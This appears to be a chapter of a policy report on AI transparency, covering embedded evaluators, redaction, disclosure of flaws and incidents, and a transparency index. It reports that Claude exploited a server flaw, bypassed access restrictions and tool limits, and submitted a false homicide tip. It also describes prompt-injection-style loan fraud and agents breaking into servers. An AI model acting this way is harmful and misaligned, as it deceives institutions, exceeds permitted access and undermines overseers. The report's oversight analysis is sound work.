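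Under the arrangement announced on 15 October 2026, six METR staff received access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace and compared the team's role to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

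METR published its largest assessment of Anthropic three weeks later. It had started the work in August, so the terms were not necessarily those of October, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions, and listed in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

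Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this estimate was very uncertain, since the team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the old one. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Its final judgement also drew on evidence that readers couldn't see, so they had to rely on METR's judgement, in its own words, "much more than would be ideal".

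A right to publish without a veto is therefore less useful than it first appears. Nobody stopped METR from reaching or announcing an inconvenient conclusion, but an outside expert who disagrees with it can't identify the source of the disagreement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is a general problem with relying on evaluators. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Researchers need to argue over the evidence in public before anyone can write such standards. Financial auditors can keep their clients' records private partly because they already share rules for interpreting them.

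In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot that followed looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

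| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | A model's internal workings, to monitor and correct its training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within that run |
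| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site; no results about internal-only models |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers, and many records of earlier tests. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce acknowledges that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

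The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and the public knows least about those models. If Transluce found a serious fault in one, the board's committee would learn of it, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce.

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo also can't publish anything it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo must find a log that shows this or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report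 the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule helps keep office gossip out of published findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its staff know.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Apollo needed that right almost immediately, when OpenAI, by Apollo's account, narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 4 December 2026).

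Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. Anthropic has granted broader access, and METR's team there can follow up on what it finds more easily than a team confined to one training run. The two companies differ less in what they let the public learn, because both control which evidence is released.

Evaluators can also leak or be hacked. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing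 sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, including Accenture's work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to accept a doubtful redaction, even if nobody asks it to.

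### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who work with evaluators have to judge what information they may share. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

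Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni described their firing by OpenAI in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

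OpenAI disputes this. It said on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers fear that the company's statements about them have discouraged its staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared. The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can remove everything he considers sensitive and still pass on something his employer considers secret, and a company can authorise an investigation without authorising every message to the investigators. A developer that redacts a safety report in California must describe the kind of information it removed. OpenAI could likewise say, without revealing any secret, whether the material concerned,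 for instance, security measures, unreleased models or business plans.

The law would not clearly have protected the three. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. It does not include outside evaluators among those recipients. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, and who decides in doubtful cases, would protect both employees and secrets.

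### Summaries, delays and sharing between developers

The simplest way to protect a sensitive detail is to publish only a verdict or a range, as every system card does in places. However, an accurate summary can still mislead readers.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

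In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public version had little reason to suspect the result was so close. Replacing "not yet by a factor of 2" with "about 2, and possibly more" would have revealed no technique to a competitor.

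Delayed publication suits information that will become less dangerous, such as a weakness that is due to be fixed. Its main drawback is that the developer may forget to publish. California requires developers to keep redacted text for five years but doesn't require them to release it afterward. A developer could instead attach a date or an event to each redaction, such as "until we retire this filter", and at that point either publish the passage or explain why it is still sensitive. Delay works poorly for information about a model's present dangers, because a fast-moving company may have newer models by the time the information comes out. METR's review of the July models, for example, appeared in November.

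Developers also share some information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information on threats and on flaws and worrying abilities in their models. If one company discovers a new way round its safeguards, the others can check whether it works on their own models before criminals try it.

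Sharing information within the forum works for dangers that all the members face. It can't work for the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, because the company's only objection was that other developers might use it. Competition law also limits what rivals can discuss. Developers outside the forum receive nothing, and the public can't easily tell how much the members share, so the forum does more for security than for transparency.

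### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography makes it possible to check some claims without trusting the developer or an evaluator. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct an unknown file from its fingerprint.

Before a test, a developer could publish cryptographic fingerprints of the files containing its questions and pass mark. If a regulator later asks for the files, it can recompute the fingerprints and check that the developer didn't lower the pass mark after seeing the results. The developer should add a long random number to each file before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, if the pass mark were a whole percentage, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possibilities and find the match. The technology is old and cheap, so the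 main obstacle is that developers aren't required to use it.

A fingerprint doesn't show that the developer ran the test. To show that, the developer would need a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. The developer could prove that the fingerprinted model correctly answered 150 of the 200 fingerprinted questions, while keeping both the model and the questions secret.

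Such proofs require far more computing than the test itself. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their method, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 questions would take one machine more than ten days. Newer methods are probably faster, but the leading models are larger, and a test of an AI agent may involve thousands of runs. Companies already sell a more practical option, chips that sign a record of the program they ran, but readers then have to trust the chip's maker.

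Even a perfect proof establishes only that the calculation took place. The questions might be too easy, the model might have seen them in training, or it might have detected the test and behaved better than usual. The developer might also offer customers a different version of the model from the one tested. An evaluator with access to the company can investigate all of these possibilities, so proofs are more likely to supplement evaluators than to replace them.

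### One evaluation written for four readers

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into company networks. With its safeguards off, the model makes five attempts on each of 40 simulated networks and takes control of 12 networks, which exceeds the developer's threshold of ten for a dangerous ability. With the safeguards on, the model succeeds in one of 200 attempts, after a tester finds wording that gets past them. The developer has no reliable fix yet, but decides to release the model with the safeguards on. One of its customers is the bank that uses language models to read loan documents. All the figures are invented.

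| Information | Public | Bank | Evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 networks of 40, and the threshold of ten | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One success in 200 with safeguards on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Summary | Summary | In full | In full |
| What the safeguards block, including harmless requests | Summary | In detail | In full | In full |
| Signs of an attack to look for in its own records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
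| Design of the simulated networks | Outline | Outline | In full | In full |
| Records of each attempt | No | No | Yes | By inspection |
| The wording that got past the safeguards | That it exists | That it exists | Yes | By inspection |

In a one-paragraph public version, the developer could state that the model crossed the threshold, give both results with the number of attempts, and explain that it has withheld one successful wording because it can't yet block that wording reliably. Readers need the number of attempts to judge how uncertain the results are. One success in 200 suggests a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be almost 3%.

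The bank needs to know that it must leave the safeguards on, that they may block its security staff's legitimate work, and what to look for if someone tries to use its system for an attack. It has no use for the records of the attempts. The developer should assume that the version it gives business customers will leak. If it has 3,000 of them and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the document, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 95%. For an evaluation team of six people with the same odds, it is 0.6%.

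The evaluator gets everything, including a version of the model with its safeguards off, and runs its own tests. Suppose it makes 1,000 further attempts with the safeguards on and succeeds in 20, a rate of 2%. The developer may have been honest, since if the true rate is 2%, a test of 200 attempts will produce at most one success about 9% of the time. But the published rate now understates the danger by a factor of four. The evaluator should be free to publish the 2%, since the figure doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack. The developer can reasonably ask it to withhold the wording of the attacks, and the evaluator should disclose that it has done so and whether this affects its conclusions.

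The regulator receives the developer's full report and the evaluator's unredacted one, with a list of everything missing from the public versions. It can ask why the developer released a model that had crossed the threshold, and whether a safeguard that fails once in 50 attempts is good enough when an attacker can try thousands of times. It can ask both questions without having its own copy of the wordings. If it doubts that the wordings are as dangerous as the developer claims, an official can read them at the developer's office.

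## Reporting flaws and incidents

System cards and regulatory filings mostly contain what a developer knew when it released a model. Researchers, customers and the developer's own staff keep finding problems afterwards. Some are flaws, which are weaknesses that could lead to harm. Others are incidents, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines as events that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. Software companies have well-established practices for reporting flaws, but these only partly suit AI models. Rules on reporting AI incidents are newer, and most of the resulting reports go to governments in confidence.

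### From discovery to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives people who can repair a flaw a head start over people who would exploit it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* explains how the company handles flaws that its models find in other organisations' software. The current version covers flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, and the process has five steps:

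1. Someone finds a possible flaw and checks that it is real. At Anthropic, a human security researcher generally confirms what the model has found.
2. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person or company that looks after the software. Anthropic says when AI discovered the flaw, and includes a suggested repair if it has one.
3. The maintainer acknowledges the report. After 15 days without a reply, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
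4. The maintainer writes and releases a repair, known as a patch.
5. The finder publishes the flaw. Anthropic aims to do this after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or when the patch comes out, if that is sooner. It generally keeps the full technical details back until 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

Without a deadline, a maintainer could leave a flaw unrepaired indefinitely while customers kept trusting the product. Anthropic may extend the deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days, because secrecy at that point mainly keeps defenders from protecting themselves.

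For flaws reported before 2027, Anthropic follows the software industry's usual period of 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. The next table compares the two schedules for a high-severity flaw reported on 1 March.

| | 90-day convention | Anthropic's policy from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | Publication on 30 May | Publication on 31 March, or 14 April with an extension |
| Patch released on 20 March | Publication around 4 May | Notice on 20 March, full details around 19 April |

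### When the flaw is in a model

Suppose the researcher who found that a hidden phrase in a bank statement gets a loan approved tries the phrase on other language models, and it works on models from three developers. Each developer then has to change its own model, and the banks may need new filters as well. A flaw in ordinary software can also affect many products, but they often share the faulty code, so one patch fixes them all.

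If the researcher publishes when the first developer is ready, she exposes the other two developers' customers, but if she waits for the slowest, nobody learns of the danger for months. Anthropic's policy for flaws that affect many software projects is to give every maintainer the necessary information before publishing. The same approach makes sense for models, with one deadline for all three developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another under their agreement, but the researcher would have to contact any developer outside the Forum herself.

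A developer also cannot easily tell when a model's flaw has been fixed. A software maintainer can rerun the attack on the patched program and understand why it fails. Retraining a model may stop one phrase but not a similar one, so the developer should test many variations and report the share that work. Suppose 60 of 500 variations worked before retraining and five worked afterwards. The rate has fallen from 12% to 1%, but a fraudster who submits 300 documents would still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt is independent.

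A deadline that assumes a complete repair is not much use for a flaw that can only be partly fixed. At the end of the agreed period, the researcher could publish a general warning and how often the phrases worked before and after the fix, while withholding the ones that still work.

Some flaws cause harm without an attacker. In lending experiments, Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models favoured applicants who belonged to a minority religion or wrote formally. No line of code causes this bias, and keeping it secret protects nobody, because fraudsters gain little from knowing about it while applicants continue to receive unfair decisions. The developer needs enough time to check the finding and warn its customers, but there is no good reason to wait 90 days.

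The developer may also deny that the behaviour is a flaw. A crash is hard to dispute, but a company can call a biased answer rare, or say that a customer used the model wrongly. When Anthropic and a software maintainer disagree about how severe a flaw is, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. This is sensible when the maintainer knows the code best, but less so for a model's social effects, where the developer has no special expertise and has a commercial interest in a low severity rating.

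### What outside researchers need

A useful report of a flaw in a model should include the model's version, the date, the exact input, any instructions the system had, and how many attempts succeeded. A screenshot alone is not enough, because models can answer the same question differently each time and companies update them often. A developer can check a claim such as "Approved 9 of 50 altered applications that it had previously refused." The report should also include who could be harmed and which other models the researcher tried. If all developers accepted the same form, the researcher could fill it in once and send it to every developer affected.

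A researcher who tests an AI system for flaws may also need legal protection. A company's terms of service may forbid users to get around its safeguards, which the researcher has to do to test them. The company could close her account or threaten to sue. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules. For AI, a safe harbour that covered only conventional security bugs would leave out researchers who test for bias or dangerous advice. A broader one could still require researchers to use their own accounts, take no more personal data than the test requires, and report dangerous findings privately first.

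A shared reporting channel would help with flaws that affect several developers. One coordinator could receive the report, work out which companies it concerns and set a common disclosure date. The coordinator should pass the dangerous details to those companies and delete its own copy as soon as it can, to avoid becoming a target for hackers.

Under Action 2 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release. The G7 governments also encourage developers to help outsiders report problems, for example by offering bounties. Reporting channels should be open to a diverse set of people where appropriate. That could include people who do no security research, such as an applicant who discovers that a model read her hospital bill as a monthly debt.

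### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI models now also find many flaws in other software. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its Mythos model for this purpose. The company also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers, and lists those findings in a public ledger. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger does not include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products.

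VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reviewed the ledger in November. Poireault (2026) gives its counts for 2 November in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
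| **Total** | **7,349** |

Maintainers patched about 208 more reported flaws in roughly two months, so repairs had not stalled. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 reported flaws for which maintainers had released a patch, whatever their status in the ledger. Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put the same total at 421 in September. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity treats a smaller count of fixes as damning, especially as it had risen by only 15 since early September, but that count omits many of the patched flaws.

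Maintainers still patched flaws more slowly than Anthropic reported them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives 5,087 as the number of findings Anthropic had reported, up from 1,596 in May. Subtracting the 629 patched flaws leaves 4,458 reports without a patch. At about 104 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing else. The real backlog may be smaller, since some reports will turn out to be wrong or too minor to need a patch.

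VulnCheck also overstates what the duplicates show. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so duplicates are not a sign, as Garrity takes them to be, that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic delayed. The September review is better evidence for Garrity's concern, because it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

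Checking reports is one cause of the delay. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It began offering unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them, through a service described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026). Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but they have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms themselves.

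Checking reported flaws can take maintainers a lot of work. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had nine left to assess. Anthropic gives a much higher rate of valid findings, saying that outside security firms judged 94.2% of those they reviewed to be real. The two results are not directly comparable because Anthropic's percentage covers only findings the firms checked and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to repair.

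Severity ratings also cause disputes. Garrity found that, of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers only 51.3%. Under Anthropic's new policy, a maintainer has 30 or 45 days depending on the rating, so an inflated rating would shorten the time available. Anthropic defers to maintainers, which should correct many of these cases if they have time to reply.

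### What the backlog does to deadlines

A 90-day period should give a maintainer enough time to repair a single flaw. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that serious flaws took about two weeks on average to fix. But if a volunteer who can handle two reports a week receives 45 at once, about 36 would remain after 30 days and about 19 after 90 days. If the finder then published them all, attackers would get a list of unrepaired flaws.

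Longer periods would avoid that, but they would also give attackers more time. If one company's model can find a flaw, an attacker with a similar model may find it too, and users cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's shorter periods. There is little sign so far that attackers have rushed to use Anthropic's discoveries. VulnCheck attributed 442 catalogued flaws to the company and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The true number may already be higher, since attackers do not announce every flaw they use, and it could rise as they get better models.

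Anthropic tries to reduce the pressure on maintainers by agreeing a pace with them before it sends large numbers of reports. Some had already asked it to slow down. This is considerate, but it delays some private reports, and until a report arrives the maintainer does not know about the flaw and no disclosure deadline is running. Anthropic acknowledges that it has confirmed many flaws it has not yet reported because it lacks the capacity. A fixed disclosure period therefore limits how long a maintainer can keep a flaw secret without limiting how long the finder can do so before reporting it.

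Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many, according to Cornelißen. For a flaw that could do little damage, saving the maintainers' time may matter more than secrecy. For the most serious flaws, the finder should send fewer reports at a time, check each one properly and offer a patch. A finder that can discover thousands of flaws with AI can reasonably be expected to use some of the same resources to repair them.

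### Proving a finding without revealing it

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to Glasswing's early results because Anthropic had withheld the details, and he called the company's "trust us" attitude a big problem. Anthropic could hardly publish thousands of unrepaired flaws, but it can publish a cryptographic commitment to each one, which creates an unalterable record of what the company knew without revealing it.

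For each finding, Anthropic writes a file that includes the software's name, the flaw's location and description, the steps to reproduce it, and its severity ratings. It then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file in its ledger, as a developer could do with its test questions. The file needs no added random number because, unlike a pass mark, it is too long and specific for an attacker to guess.

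Anthropic then reveals more in stages:

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The fingerprint and the date of the commitment |
| After the private report | Also the finding's status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
| After the disclosure period | Also the software's name, the type of flaw and, usually, the original file |

At the last stage, anyone can download the original file and check it against the fingerprint in the ledger. Even the name of the software stays secret until then, because attackers who knew it would know where to look.

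A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed when the fingerprint appeared. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that Anthropic reported it promptly or that the stated commitment date is right. Anthropic takes that date from its own records, and it can be earlier than when the company computed or first listed the fingerprint. An outsider who wants firm evidence of timing has to save a copy of the ledger.

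A dishonest company could also commit to thousands of worthless findings and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a fingerprint, so withdrawn findings and duplicates remain visible, which allowed Garrity to count them. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering it had counted many duplicates. The commitments did not make the original totals correct, but the public record made it hard to correct them unnoticed.

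Researchers who report flaws in AI models could use the same method. If the researcher in the loan example published a fingerprint of her report on the day she sent it, the developer could not later deny what she had told it. She would still need an acknowledgement to prove that the developer had received the report.

### Reporting incidents across borders

Reporting a flaw early may leave time to prevent harm. After an incident, the people affected need to know what happened, and other organisations need to know whether the same thing could happen to them. Action 4 of the Hiroshima code covers incidents, but the G7 governments set no deadline for reporting and name no office to receive the reports.

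The OECD has tried to make AI incident reports comparable. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries can adapt the framework to their own laws, but the framework itself does not oblige any company to report. Its value depends on different authorities recording the same facts. If banks in France and Canada use the same model and both discover that it misreads medical bills, matching records would let someone notice that the cases have a common cause.

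The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). One entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), describes an experiment in which internal states resembling emotions led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail and cheat in simulations. No real harm occurred. The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view. Such a monitor helps people follow events that are already public, but it cannot replace a company's report of something only the company has seen.

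Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing an incident reporting system, starting with its purpose. A government that wants to punish negligence needs to know who was responsible. If it wants companies to learn from one another, it should also collect reports of near misses, and may get more of them by promising confidentiality. For example, American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. It would be hard to serve both purposes with a single system, because companies will volunteer less if each report can become evidence against them.

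### Legal deadlines

Some governments have made reporting compulsory for the most serious incidents.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
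| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The developer need not publish the report |
| EU code of practice for the most advanced models | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Normally nothing, because authorities must protect confidential information |
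| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and the most serious disruption | The national authority where the incident happened | Normally nothing, for the same reason |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU code makes this duty more specific. Companies that have not signed the code must still comply with the Act.

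The American laws apply to a narrower set of events. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The EU definition also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a bank's loan system illegally discriminated against women, the system's developer might have to report that in the EU once the rules for such systems apply, but not under California's law.

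A short deadline helps a regulator warn others while the danger continues, but it also means the first report will contain guesses. A developer may not be able to establish why a model behaved as it did within New York's 72 hours, but it can report what happened, who may be affected and whether it has stopped the problem. It can explain the cause later.

In all four cases, most of the information goes to an authority and little reaches the public. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw is unrepaired or an investigation is under way. It is harder to justify a year later, when a customer choosing between two models would want to know which had been involved in more incidents and could not find out from an anonymised summary.

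### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites during tests and in the company's own work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

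Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached homicide investigators. They didn't explain why it was flagged, so it is unclear whether another false tip would be too.

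ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It told the public what Claude had done but withheld the organisations' names and some detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The security concern is convincing for the server, since naming its owner could have led attackers to it. It matters less for an ordinary public form, and the police discussed their own case openly on the day of the report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder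 website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and said the company must stop such incidents from affecting city systems without the city's knowledge. If the tip had reached a detective in July, he could have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist, and a warning in October would have come too late.

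Anthropic considers the impact of the October cases minimal, and much less severe than earlier incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. It published the report voluntarily, and none of the laws in the table above would clearly have required it to, because a false tip that harmed nobody is far from a catastrophe. But the police complained that they had no chance to assess the impact themselves, and Anthropic's own assessment does not resolve that complaint.

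Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied from the date of discovery, it would have required a report by 1 October, six days before the police heard, but the other 72 days of delay would have remained. Legal deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, so a company that monitors its models poorly can meet every deadline and still tell people months late.

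The earlier break-ins show how hard detection can be. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 records of Claude's activity and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator, it found records that the scan had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it discovered the false tip.

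After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This should prevent similar incidents in those tests more reliably than searching old records faster would, but it does not cover all of Claude's web use.

The nine days between discovery and notification were more clearly within Anthropic's control. The company may have needed that time to understand all the cases in its report, but the date, time and wording of the tip would have been enough for the police to find it and make sure nobody was acting on it.

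## How much developers disclose and what it achieves

Anthropic chose to publish its report on the false police tip. Another company might not have, and outsiders can't count incidents that a company never discloses. But they can draw up a list of questions and check which ones each company has answered publicly, as several groups of researchers have done. Their results give a rough idea of how far developers follow Principle 1.3.

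### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build on, such as the language model in the bank's loan system. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other American universities have scored the developers of these models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each item a company discloses adequately. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models of May 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

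Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, including data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, such as its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use. A developer can earn a point, for example, by disclosing how much energy the final training run used or which outside organisations tested the model's risks.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. They compiled reports on six more from public sources and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored the answers independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct or add to their reports, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

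| Developer | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral AI | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

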